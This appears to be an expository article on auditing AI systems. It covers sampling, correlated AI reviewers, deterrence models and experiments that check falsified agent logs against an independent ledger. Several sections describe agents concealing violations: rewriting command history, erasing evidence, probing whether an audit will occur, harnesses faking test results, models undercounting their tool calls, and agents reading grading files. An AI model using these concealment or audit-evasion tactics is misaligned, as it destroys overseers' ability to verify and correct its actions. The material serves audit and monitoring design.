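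The list auditors sample from matters as much as the sample size. If they pick entries from the AI's log, a consultation missing from the log can't be selected. The appointment system is a better list, as long as the AI can't edit it. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026), which describes a cryptographic way to draw such samples, acknowledges that only external evidence can reveal items missing from the list. It also counts a selected item as a failure if nobody can produce it. This is sensible, because otherwise a hospital could improve its score by losing the worst recordings.

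### Why rare, grave errors escape

Suppose that ten of the 100,000 notes leave out a serious drug allergy. A sample of 299 has about a 3% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 3,000 has a 26% chance. Even if the auditors did every calculation correctly, the hospital could pass its 1% standard year after year without finding these omissions.

An election audit avoids this problem because it only has to confirm the overall result. If the scanner misreads ten ballots out of 10,000 and Alice leads by 1,000 votes, she still wins, and mistakes in her favour may cancel mistakes in Bob's. The audit can safely miss errors that are too rare to change the winner. But a patient whose note is wrong isn't protected by the accuracy of the other 99,999 notes, and errors in different patients' notes don't cancel out. Each patient's note has only a 0.3% chance of being among the 299 checked.

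If a sample of ballots casts doubt on an election result, officials can also count every ballot before anyone takes office. A hospital could check all its notes after finding errors in a sample, but by then doctors may already have relied on them to prescribe.

Random samples are therefore good for measuring how often an AI makes ordinary mistakes and for exposing a fault that affects many cases. For rare errors with serious consequences, an organization needs to check every case in which such an error could occur. The hospital might compare the allergy entry with the recording whenever the pharmacy dispenses a drug that often causes reactions. It should identify those cases from the pharmacy's records rather than the AI's notes, because a case would go unchecked if the AI's note left out the drug.

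Sampling is unnecessary when both records are digital and in a fixed format, because a short program can compare all of them. It can, for example, match every payment in the invoice AI's log with the bank's list of transfers. Checking takes much more work when somebody has to listen to a recording, read a letter or count cartons.

### Can a second AI do the checking?

A second AI could listen to all 100,000 recordings. Auditors of AI agents already have more text than people can read. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes an investigation involving about 1,300 agent transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). The investigators used AI to help and then had to decide whether to believe it.

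A second checker adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Survey statisticians measure this with the effective number of independent checkers:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of checkers and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine checkers count as nine if their errors are unrelated (r = 0), but as only one if they all fail on the same cases (r = 1). The effective number of checkers can't exceed 1/r, however many an organization adds, so a correlation of 0.5 limits it to two.

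Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly errors were correlated across nine AI models from seven companies. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If the errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time.

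Agreement among the models was also poor evidence that their answer was right. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases, compared with an expected 0.02% for independent judges. Using different vendors barely helped, and the most strongly correlated pair was one model from Anthropic and one from Google.

These figures may not apply directly to audits, because the models date from 2024 and 2025 and classifying sentences is unlike checking an invoice. Many of the pairs were also ambiguous, so some shared "errors" may have been reasonable readings that most of the human labellers did not share. Ambiguity can't explain all of the shared errors, though, because on pairs where at least 80% of the labellers agreed, the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones.

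Ghanem and Al-Bander use Kohli's result in a model of audits. They assume that each reviewer misses 10% of faults. Two independent reviewers would then both miss 1%. If their errors are as correlated as those of Kohli's judges, they both miss 4.9%. In this model, some faults defeat every reviewer that shares a component with the audited system. For example, a supplier's note might contain hidden instructions that fool every AI built on the same underlying model. If such faults make up a share γ of all faults, and each reviewer independently misses a share q of the rest, the chance that k reviewers all miss a fault is

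γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ

The second term shrinks towards zero as k grows, but γ remains. Ghanem and Al-Bander put γ at 4.6%, so nine reviewers would do only slightly better than two.

Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge, in response to a critique by Taiko Toeda, that this number is the largest floor the data allow. Faults might instead range smoothly from easy to hard to detect, with none that every reviewer is bound to miss. Under such a model, the correlation between pairs of reviewers can be the same, but nine reviewers would together miss only 0.94% of faults. Researchers can't tell the two models apart by measuring pairs, so they would have to plant known faults and test groups of three or more reviewers.

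Ghanem and Al-Bander also grade an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on three scales: who controls the auditor, how much technology the auditor shares with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence. The lowest of the three grades is the audit's overall grade. They apply these scales to a company whose internal team checks a purchasing agent with a second agent from the same model family, using logs that the provider controls. In the model, this audit finds and reports 5.9% of the faults that those logs could reveal.

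The 5.9% deserves little weight. It is the product of an assumed 60% chance that the team reports what it finds and a 9.9% chance, also based on assumptions, that the second agent catches what the first missed. Plausible changes to the assumptions move the result between 2.0% and 15.7%. It is a more robust finding that the audit never detects an operator's alteration of the logs. Even an auditor appointed by a regulator and using entirely different technology detects none of these alterations if it has only the provider's logs. This follows directly from how Ghanem and Al-Bander set up the model, but it agrees with Zhao's proofs about what an auditor can conclude from an agent's own log.

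A second AI can therefore check existing records, but it does not add an independent one. It can easily read the storekeeper's receipt and may notice that the first AI read 340 as 400. Without a receipt, any number of additional AIs would have only the first AI's entry to read. For simple comparisons, a hand-written program is preferable because it does not share a model with the audited AI, though a shared data connection can still introduce errors.

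Ghanem and Al-Bander's model has no term for false alarms, so more checking always looks better in it. In practice, people have to review what an AI flags. In *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) model a regulator with limited staff and find that partial investment in AI monitoring can produce congestion rather than deterrence.

Suppose 100 of the hospital's 100,000 notes are faulty, and a second AI flags 90 of these along with 2% of the good ones. Staff would have to review nearly 2,100 flagged notes to find the 90. That is a lot of work, but checking the same number of notes at random would find only about two faulty ones. It is probably best to let the second AI choose which recordings people listen to first, and to also check a random sample of unflagged notes to measure what it misses.

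### When the AI can react to the audit

Everything so far treats errors as accidents. Random checks can also discourage deliberate violations, and then the audit need not catch every one. Suppose someone gains G from a violation that goes undetected and loses R if an auditor detects it. If the chance of detection is p, honesty pays at least as well when

p ≥ G / (G + R)

To deter cheating, the penalty must be at least 9 times the gain if the chance of detection is 10%, and at least 19 times if it is 5%. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which proposes audits of companies that train AI models for customers, shows that the chance of detection depends heavily on the number of violations. If auditors check 10 of 200 items at random, they have a 5% chance of finding a single bad item. With ten bad items, the chance of finding at least one rises to 41%, and a penalty of about 1.45 times the gain is enough.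 Small samples therefore deter widespread cheating much more easily than one serious violation.

*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* warns that secret repeat attempts weaken an audit. If a cheat can secretly run a 10% audit five times and submit the most favourable result, the cheat is caught only if all five runs detect the violation. The chance of that is one in 100,000, so the penalty would have to be 99,999 times the gain to deter cheating.

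In an election, the ballots are fixed before the sample is drawn, but an AI agent may still be able to change its behaviour afterwards (*Blindfold*, 2026). It may also tamper with the evidence. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) models this problem, prompted by a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents tried to disguise their actions. The agent in the model chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action. If it picks the unauthorised one, it also chooses how much effort to put into hiding it, for instance by rewriting its command history or working through a part of the system that keeps fewer logs.

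With people, the size of a penalty has practical limits, because a fine can't take more than a person owns and nobody has to accept a job with ruinous penalties. An AI's developer writes the objective on which the agent trains and can make the penalty in it as large as it likes. Gans and Holden find that rare random audits can then deter every type of agent on three conditions:

- The evidence of a violation survives attempts to hide it.
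- The agent can't learn before acting whether an audit will take place.
- The penalty can be larger than the loss of the reward for the task.

An invented example shows how the conditions work. One agent would gain 1.5 points from a violation and another would gain 2. Each keeps the gain even if caught, but then pays a penalty. Hiding the violation costs 1 point. An audit always detects a violation that the agent has not hidden, and detects a hidden one only if some evidence is left. Each agent picks the cheaper way to violate, and does so only if its gain exceeds the expected cost:

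| Audit rate | Penalty in points | Chance that evidence survives hiding | Cheaper way to violate | Expected cost | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 20% | In the open | 1.0 | 10% |
| 30% | 10 | 20% | Hidden | 1.6 | 6% |
| 10% | 60 | 20% | Hidden | 2.2 | 2% |
| 100% | 60 | 0% | Hidden | 1.0 | 0% |

At an audit rate of 10% and a penalty of 10, both agents commit the violation openly. Raising the audit rate to 30% deters the agent with 1.5 to gain. The other agent continues but now finds it worthwhile to hide, so its chance of detection falls from 10% to 6%. Gans and Holden prove that stronger auditing can have this effect, and that the harm to third parties from the remaining violations can rise. A fall in detected violations may therefore mean that agents behave better, or that the ones still misbehaving have become harder to catch.

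Raising the penalty to 60 points deters both agents even at a 10% audit rate, because some evidence survives. If hiding destroys all the evidence, an agent that commits a violation loses at most the 1 point it gives up to hide it. Both agents then commit the violation even when auditors check every case, however large the penalty is.

When evidence can be erased, changing the audit rate or the penalty is not enough. The developer can make the evidence harder to destroy, increase what the agent loses by hiding a violation, or remove some of the ways to hide it. The developer can also reward the agent for stopping. If a task has no permitted solution and stopping earns nothing, an agent that risks only its reward for the task has nothing to lose by trying a forbidden method. If stopping earned 1.2 points, the agent with 2 points to gain from a violation would be only 0.8 points better off committing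 it, and it would lose more than that by hiding it.

Random checking can also fail if an agent can find out in advance whether the auditors will check. Suppose the agent with 2 points to gain from a violation can give up 0.5 points to find this out. It would then commit the violation only when no audit was coming, and at an audit rate of 10% it would come out 1.3 points ahead on average. The size of the penalty is irrelevant because the agent never incurs it, and the auditors would have to check 75% of cases to make the scheme unprofitable. Gans and Holden point out that the rare but severe audits that large penalties allow are the most exposed to this kind of spying.

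The model assumes that the agent understands the odds and acts on its objective. Gans and Holden concede that a penalty written into the objective may not change which action an agent prefers, and that hiding may take none of an agent's own resources if it uses the developer's computers. Both points make large penalties less dependable, so evidence that the agent can't destroy matters more.

*Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) comes to a similar view using a model of a population of agents. Its agents attack the record when they expect an audit, can reach the record and think they may well escape detection. If they can't reach the record, a credible audit doesn't carry this risk. If they expect no audit, they leave the record alone, but the audit doesn't influence their behaviour. The paper adds that real agents might learn from watching others go unpunished, so deterrence would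 wear off unless they sometimes saw auditors catch a violation.

An independent record satisfies the first of Gans and Holden's conditions only if the agent can't bypass it. Such a record also helps with the second condition, because auditors can wait until the agent has finished before randomly choosing which actions to check, as election officials do with ballots. The agent then can't discover the selection while it works.

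## Experiments that check an agent's log against an outside record

Zhao's proofs show that an auditor needs a record from outside the agent's control, but they can't show how well comparing an agent's log with that record works on the untidy logs of real software. In *Hearsay*, Dai and colleagues measured this by keeping an outside record of several hundred runs by AI coding agents, falsifying the agents' logs, and testing whether a seal, a reader or a line-by-line comparison would expose the changes.

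Few auditors would have such a record today. The same study examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and none kept a tamper-evident log that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Fourteen either kept no lasting record of a session or rewrote or deleted it in normal operation. The other two kept a record and only added to it. An AI model scored the frameworks and had to quote the code behind each score. A model from another vendor also found no framework that met the standard. Human annotators did not check these scores, only scores on other properties, where they agreed with the model on 26 of 33, just under the researchers' 80% minimum.

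### Five harnesses and a ledger

The main experiments used five coding harnesses: aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent. Each harness tried to fix the same fourteen bugs twice, with at most seven minutes per attempt. Eight of the bugs recreated faults from real production incidents using invented data, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of bugs from open-source projects.

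The agents used Claude Sonnet 5 in the first 140 runs and DeepSeek V4 Pro in the next 140. A third set of 84 runs used GPT-5.5 and three of the harnesses.

The researchers call their outside record a ledger. It covers two things every harness must do: call its AI model and act on the computer. A logging program between the harness and the model copied every request and reply, and another recorder listed every process that started and every file that changed. The ledger accepts only additions, and a public service timestamps its latest hash. The mechanism takes about 230 lines of code, excluding the rules for reading each harness's log format.

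### Matching in both directions

Suppose an agent is repairing a payment program, and its harness writes a false log. In this invented example, the two records differ in three places:

| Outside ledger | Agent's log | Result of matching |
|---|---|---|
| "I will run the payment tests first" | The same | No difference |
| The command that runs the tests | Nothing | Omitted entry |
| "1 payment test failed, 11 passed" | "All 12 payment tests passed" | Changed entry |
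| Nothing | "I ran the tests again and they all pass" | Added entry |

Looking up each ledger entry in the log exposes the missing command, and looking up each log entry in the ledger exposes the added sentence. The changed test result fails both checks. An auditor does the same when tracing payments from the invoice AI's log to the bank statement and back.

The program compares text word for word, ignoring differences in spacing and formatting, so nobody has to judge whether an entry is plausible. But a harness also writes some text that never passes between it and the model, such as a notice that it did not carry out an action. The second check would flag all such text as added entries, so the researchers gave that check a list of exemptions based on where text appears in the log, not on its wording.

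### A seal on a false log

For the first comparison, the researchers modified aider so that it falsified its log while it worked. In fourteen runs, it left out the model's first reply. In another fourteen, it added a paragraph the model never wrote, with the claim that the agent had re-run the tests and they had all passed.

A hash chain over the log verified on all 28 runs. The two-way matching flagged all 28 and none of 28 unaltered aider logs. The hash chain's failure to detect the problem is unsurprising, but the result confirms that the problem arises in working software and takes very little effort to create.

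### What readers notice

Auditors often have to read a log and decide whether to believe it. Three AI models read the logs of the first 140 runs, along with the failing test's output and the final code changes, and tried to name the fault that the agent had worked on. A majority of three AI graders judged Claude Sonnet 5 right in 91% of runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 81% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 74%. None of the models exceeded 17% when given only the final code. Five people also read one run of each task, and their majority answer was right in eleven of the fourteen runs.

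The readers were much worse at noticing tampering. The researchers omitted, changed or added an entry in copies of 115 logs, then asked about altered and unaltered copies separately:

| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Unaltered copies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

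Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also wrongly flagged two in every five unaltered logs. Omissions were especially hard to notice. Claude caught 39% of them, the human panel 35% and DeepSeek 22%.

These figures depend on how well the researchers hid the changes. They kept revising their method until Claude Sonnet 5, shown both copies side by side, picked the altered one only 57.5% of the time. The human readers were volunteers whom the researchers knew, and trained auditors might do better.

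What a reader is asked to look for also affects what it notices. When Claude was asked to explain what happened in the fourteen runs with the false paragraph about passing tests, it quoted the paragraph as the agent's report every time. When the researchers asked directly whether the log was faithful, it identified the paragraph as suspect every time. The direct question helped little with omissions. Claude distrusted seven of the fourteen logs with a missing reply, but also five of thirteen accurate logs.

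The AI readers also overrated their evidence. Gemini described 96% of the passages it cited as resting on more than the agent's own statements, but under the researchers' rules only 41% did. For Claude, the figures were 87% and 69%. At most 22% of any reader's citations were to material the harness had not written.

Giving the readers the ledger hardly changed how often they named the right fault, but it raised the share of their citations to outside material by 5 to 12 percentage points. The researchers didn't test whether the ledger helped readers find alterations, so the results below support using a program to compare the two records much more strongly than they support giving both to a busy person.

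### How many alterations the matching found

On the altered logs from the first set of runs, the matching flagged 98 of 115. The researchers had written its rules using those same logs, so the later sets are a fairer test. After the third set, they also ran the two remaining harnesses with GPT-5.5:

| Logs | Added entries | Changed entries | Omitted entries | All alterations | Clean logs flagged for added entries |
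|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second set | 38 of 43 | 28 of 28 | 43 of 44 | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| Third set | 19 of 19 | 16 of 17 | 29 of 30 | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two remaining harnesses | 21 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 21 of 21 | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The single false alarm in the second set is misleading because the researchers wrote some of the exemptions after reading these logs. With only the exemptions they had named beforehand, the check flagged 37 of the 115 clean logs. Most of these flags had the same harmless cause, a final tool output that the harness did not need to send back to the model.

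The third set is the best evidence because the researchers fixed every rule and exemption before the first run. The check raised no false alarms in 84 logs, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.5%, by the same arithmetic as for the hospital's notes. The runs also repeated the same fourteen tasks, so they were not fully independent. The rules were strict enough to detect mismatches, since the check flagged all 199 clean logs that the researchers compared with the ledger of a different task.

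The result for the two remaining harnesses also depends on a correction to the scoring program. The program, which the researchers had chosen in advance, could not properly read opencode's altered logs and found only three of the eight omissions. It found all eight after the researchers changed how it decoded the files. Without that change, the total would be 47 of 56.

Exemptions can hide real changes even when the researchers fix them in advance. In the third set, they suppressed 59 false findings on clean logs, so the matching would be impractical without them. But an exemption also hid the only changed entry that the check missed in that set, a final output altered to show a failed test as passed. An organization that adopts this method would need someone to write a list of exemptions for each log format and to check what it hides.

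### Calls missing from an honest log

The matching also revealed omissions that the researchers had not planted. SWE-agent, a well-known open-source harness, was leaving some of the model's tool calls out of its own log. In the third set, 37 of the 412 calls were missing, spread over 19 of its 28 runs. In 21 cases, the model had made several calls at once, which SWE-agent refuses. In another 14, it had used a setting that SWE-agent does not accept. The other two are unexplained. SWE-agent reported the refusals to the model but logged neither the calls nor the refusals.

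Most of these missing entries were therefore attempts that the harness had blocked, so they changed nothing on the computer. An auditor might still need them, for instance to check whether an agent had tried something forbidden. Of 365 unaltered logs from the three sets, 33 had an omission or a mislabelled entry that could mislead a reader, and SWE-agent had written 31 of those logs. This proportion is more useful than the detection rates for judging how often ordinary logs are wrong, although it depends on the harness.

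### When the model receives the same false result

A harness could also give the model false information and write the same information in the log, so the two accounts would agree. To test this, the researchers modified mini-SWE-agent to replace a failing test's output with passing output before it reached either the model or the log. Eleven of the fourteen runs had a failing result to replace.

The ledger's copy of the model traffic did not help because it contained the false result that the harness had sent. But the process recorder had stored each test's exit code, the number a program returns when it ends, which is zero only if the program succeeded. The exit codes exposed the false result in all eleven runs, and the check raised no false alarms in fourteen normal runs.

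The agent repaired the bug in twelve of the fourteen runs anyway. In the other two, Claude correctly reported from the log alone that the bug remained. When Claude also had the ledger, it wrongly reported both times that the agent had fixed the bug. Two runs are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that a second record can make a reader more confident in something false.

The logging program recorded the model traffic independently, but the harness had supplied the contents. Similarly, if the invoice AI's harness misread the dock receipt before calling the model, even a perfect copy of the traffic would contain the error. Like the exit code, the original receipt records the information before the harness can change it.

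### Limits of the ledger

The ledger misses some material because it doesn't cross either of the points the ledger covers. For example, the final output of a run usually doesn't go back to the model, and the process recorder stores whether the program succeeded but not the output text. The check for added entries ignores prompts that the harness writes, since no outside record confirms them. An adversary who knew the rules exposed one gap in the matching, which the researchers then repaired.

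The method also assumes that the operator, the organization running the agent, is honest, because the operator controls the ledger and could rewrite it. An auditor could ask the company that provides the AI model for its own copy of the traffic. In the third set, the provider's copies of all 708 calls were identical to the ledger's, and the matching gave the same results with either. But for the two harnesses added later, the provider returned only about three quarters of the calls. An auditor who plans to rely on these copies should first find out what the provider keeps and for how long.

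The harness must also be unable to write to the ledger or reach the model by another route. The researchers assumed this in the first set of experiments. In the third set, they enforced it with separate database permissions and a closed network, and no run made an outside connection.

The ledger needs to hold about 1.08 times as much data as the logs it checks. The researchers' ledger used 2.78 times as much because two harnesses rewrite their whole log at every step and the ledger kept every copy. The logging program typically delayed a model call by about a thousandth of a second.

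The detection rates may not hold elsewhere, because all the tasks were short coding jobs on one computer, where the researchers could record every process. An agent that works for days across several companies' systems would leave traces in many places, and some of those companies may not share their records.

### Related results

Nobody appears to have published a replication or a conflicting result by early December 2026. The closest support comes from *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), which ran two small models three times on each of eight simple reconciliation cases, for 48 runs in all. The software recorded each tool call when the tool finished and again in the agent's log. Khatchadourian then deleted either the first call or every call from copies of the log. Comparing the two records detected all 96 deletions and flagged none of the 48 unaltered logs. A check that looked only for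 tools the task required caught half of the deletions.

That experiment also tested whether running the agent several times and comparing its logs could replace a second record. The logs agreed perfectly even after the deletions, because the same calls were missing each time. However, the log and the second record came from the same running program, so the experiment supports the comparison method but did not test independent observation.

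An agent's log may have only one line for a helper script, even if the script reads private keys and uploads them. To capture such activity, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSpy*, recorded the system calls and network traffic of an agent and every program it started. They ran each of 77 tasks three times. Among the tasks where all three runs passed the tests, they found activity unrelated to the task in 18% and an agent reading the files used for grading in 7%. They measured no significant slowdown from the recording. How much is captured still depends on the recorder. For example, the portable version of *ExecWeave* (2026), a similar system, captures less detail.

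A simpler design checks only the model and assumes that the harness's records are accurate. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the harness signs a receipt for every tool call, and a program compares the model's statements with the receipts. This check is useful because models can misreport their tool calls. In an experiment in *The Civilization Framework* (2026), models' own counts of their calls differed from the transcript in 30.4% of trials, and every error was an undercount. But a harness that left a call out of its log could also leave out the receipt, so this design does not replace a record kept outside the harness.

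Zhao proposes a further test that would be closer to an auditor's work. Researchers would plant known violations, keep a complete reference record, and then delete parts of the evidence, including the independent record. They would measure how often auditors reached the right verdict, how often they wrongly accused the agent, and whether they recognised when the remaining records were not enough to reach a verdict.

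## Experiments on whether a human check stays independent

In many organizations, a person checks the AI's work, such as the manager who approves its invoices or the doctor who signs its notes. Whether that person adds an independent record depends on how much the AI's output shapes what they write. The human panel that read agents' logs caught only 37% of the altered copies, but its members could not know what the agents had done. Voters who check a printed ballot do know what it should contain, because they have just made the choices themselves.

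### Voters and their printed ballots

For *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (2020), Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues set up a mock polling place in two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan, where 241 people chose candidates on a touchscreen, collected a printed ballot and fed it into a scanner. The researchers had programmed the machines to change the voter's choice in one of the 13 contests on every printout, but participants thought they were testing how easy a new machine was to use.

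Among the 91 people who got no prompting, 40% looked at the printout for at least two seconds, and 6.6% told a poll worker that something was wrong. In a real election, a later hand count would not expose such an attack, because the auditors would be counting the altered paper. The researchers then tried several ways of getting people to check:

| Prompt | Voters | Looked at the printout | Told a poll worker of an error |
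|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 40% | 7% |
| Sign above the scanner | 30 | 13% | 7% |
| Spoken reminder before voting | 30 | 47% | 7% |
| After printing: "the paper ballot is the official record" | 25 | 92% | 16% |
| After printing: have you reviewed each selection? | 31 | 39% | 13% |
| List of candidates to vote for, plus the "official record" reminder | 13 | 100% | 39% |
| List of candidates to vote for, plus the question about reviewing | 21 | 95% | 86% |

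The "official record" reminder got nearly everyone to look at the printout, but few of them reported an error. The list seems to have mattered more, because it gave voters something to compare the printout with. Voters who followed their list exactly noticed the change 73% of the time, while only one of the eight who departed from it noticed.

The groups were small, and only the last one reported significantly more errors than the voters without a prompt. The names on the list were also random, so people may have taken unusual care over candidates they had not chosen. Bernhard and colleagues tentatively recommend that voters bring their own lists, but did not test this. When asked about reviewing the printout, one voter replied, "I checked it on the screen, it better be right." Others noticed a discrepancy, but some of them wondered whether it was their own mistake.

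As the detection rate falls, complaints fall even faster, because each voter who corrects an error adds a complaint and forces the attacker to alter another ballot. Suppose 100,000 people vote and an attack leaves the wrong candidate ahead by 500 votes. The machines must have switched at least 250 votes that nobody corrected. If voters catch 6.6% of altered ballots, the machines have to alter 268, and officials hear 18 complaints. If voters catch 86%, the machines have to alter 1,786, and officials hear 1,536 complaints. In general, if m is the margin as a share of votes and d is the detection rate, the share of voters who complain is at least md / [2(1 − d)].

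Later work measured separately whether voters looked at their printout and whether those who looked noticed a change. *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question* (Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore, 2020) describes a similar mock election with 108 people in Houston. Only 25 examined their printout, but 19 of those found a change. Reminders raised the share who examined it from 2% to 44%. The researchers concluded that the main problem is motivation. That is hard to reconcile with the Ann Arbor group in which 92% looked and 16% reported an error, but all the Houston voters had a list to check against, which may explain the difference.

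In *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*, Kortum, Byrne and colleagues (2022) then gave 64 people a list and told them their job was to find differences. The participants judged 99.8% of 1,440 contests correctly. Most contests were unaltered, which inflates that figure, but the design implies that about 224 were altered, and participants missed only three. Checking took an average of 57 seconds for five contests and nearly four minutes for 40.

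Real voters rarely spend that long. In a study obtained by the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, observers watched more than 4,000 Georgia voters on election day in 2020. A fifth did not check the printout at all, 31% looked for less than a second, 30% for one to five seconds, and 19% for longer. At the pace of the 2022 experiment, five seconds is not quite enough to check one contest. The observers could not measure how often voters notice misprints, because no misprinted ballots were reported. In a smaller study published by NIST, the 35 voters also had no strong habit of checking what the machine printed.

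People can therefore check a machine's text almost perfectly when they have their own record and checking is their task. Someone approving an AI's work at the end of a long day often has no such record and hasn't been assigned to check the text.

### Radiologists shown a wrong answer

A radiologist has no list of correct answers and must form a judgment from the image. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can distort that judgment. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious the image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

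| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group got fewer than half the ratings right after a wrong suggestion. The comparison combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice, so it overstates the harm. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated. Its 30% error rate is high for a product in use. Radiologists might be less wary if errors were rarer, but more wary if they were responsible for a real patient, and the experiment can't show which effect is larger.

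In a July 2026 study from the University of Nottingham, ten readers examined 60 cases without a commercial AI and again with it six weeks later, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The human check mattered most in the 14 cases where the AI had failed to mark a cancer. On those cases, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI, a drop of nearly half. The sample of cancers and readers was small, and cancers are far rarer in routine screening.

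False alarms had the opposite effect in the same study. For healthy breasts that the AI had wrongly marked, readers correctly dismissed 39% of cases with the AI and 21% without it. Readers examine a spot because it is marked, and they have no such prompt when the AI misses a cancer. The reason attention was lost is less clear, because the reported differences in gaze were tiny (for instance, 0.54 against 0.56 seconds per fixation) and *Automation bias in action* (2026), apparently a conference abstract of the same study, links that difference to the false alarms instead of the missed cancers.

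False alarms from AI also influence some readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 scans of brain arteries with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that did not exist, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the mark. Very experienced readers called it unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the mark.

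All these experiments included more AI errors than a clinic would normally see. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in routine care, in which a chatbot prepared reports for specialists. A classifier did barely better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had the report from the notes of those who didn't, which is evidence against wholesale copying. But this result is an average over all notes, so it doesn't show what the doctors did when the report was wrong.

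### Answering before the AI's answer appears

One safeguard is to have people record their own judgment before they see the AI's. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven of them saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight recorded a provisional reading, then saw the AI's output and could revise their reading.

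The AI displayed a red triangle beside any finding to which it gave a score of 60% or more. Findings just above and just below that line should look much alike, so comparing them gives a rough measure of the triangle's pull:

| Radiologists | Called present at a score of 55–59% (no triangle) | Called present at 60–65% (triangle) |
|---|---|---|
| Had the AI's output from the start | 20% | 48% |
| Recorded their own reading first | 25% | 40% |

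The radiologists who read the X-rays before uncovering the triangles hardly changed anything afterward, so most of their 15-point difference must come from the X-rays themselves. The other group's difference was 28 points, so the triangle accounts for about 13 of those points. In a later breakdown, nearly all of the triangle's effect was on findings that were not critical to the animal's health.

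The radiologists who read first changed only 70 of their 10,560 readings, about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. This kept their final answers close to their own judgment, but they also passed up good advice, since the AI was more accurate than either group. The researchers detected no increase in time from recording a reading first. The study was small, the researchers had picked some of the X-rays for difficulty, and the radiologists knew that no animal's treatment depended on their answers.

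Other people defer to an AI much more readily. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports on 27 people who answered reasoning problems before seeing an AI's answer. The analysis was post hoc, so the result is exploratory.

In the 206 cases where a person's first answer differed from the AI's, people switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time when they had the lowest confidence in their own, and 36% of the time when they had the highest. A final answer may therefore be the person's own or the AI's, and an auditor can tell which only if somebody kept the person's first answer.

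*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent test of whether it matters if doctors see an AI's analysis before or after giving their own answers. The trial gave written cases to 70 US doctors and a customized version of the language model GPT-4. Twenty-seven doctors saw the AI's analysis before answering, and the other 43 answered first and then revised. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing the analysis and 82% after, while those who saw it first scored 85%. The 3-point gap between the final scores could be chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the doctors who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

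The doctors' answers also influenced the AI. Doctors who answered first usually pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly separate analysis contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. An AI that sees the doctor's answer can't give an independent second opinion, so the software should give it only the case. The cases were written summaries that doctors worked through in an hour, and Everett and colleagues present their results as hypotheses to test in clinics.

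### What each kind of entry is worth to an auditor

The timing of a person's entry determines what it adds to the AI's log:

| The person's entry | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|
| A reading recorded before the AI's output appears | What the person concluded from the original image, recording or document |
| A reading recorded afterwards | What the person concluded with the AI's help |
| A signature under the AI's text | That a named person accepted the text |

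Only the reading a person records before seeing the AI's output is an independent record. It stays independent even if the person later defers to the AI, provided the organization seals it and stores it where neither the person nor the AI can change it. The person also has to work from the original material. A radiologist who starts from a scan the AI has marked up, or a doctor who starts from the AI's summary, has already seen the AI's output, even if the form labels their reading as independent.

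An independent check can still be wrong. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI alone scored about 90%, well above the doctors' first answers, so a disagreement would often have been due to the doctor's mistake. An auditor can use disagreements to choose which cases to examine more closely.

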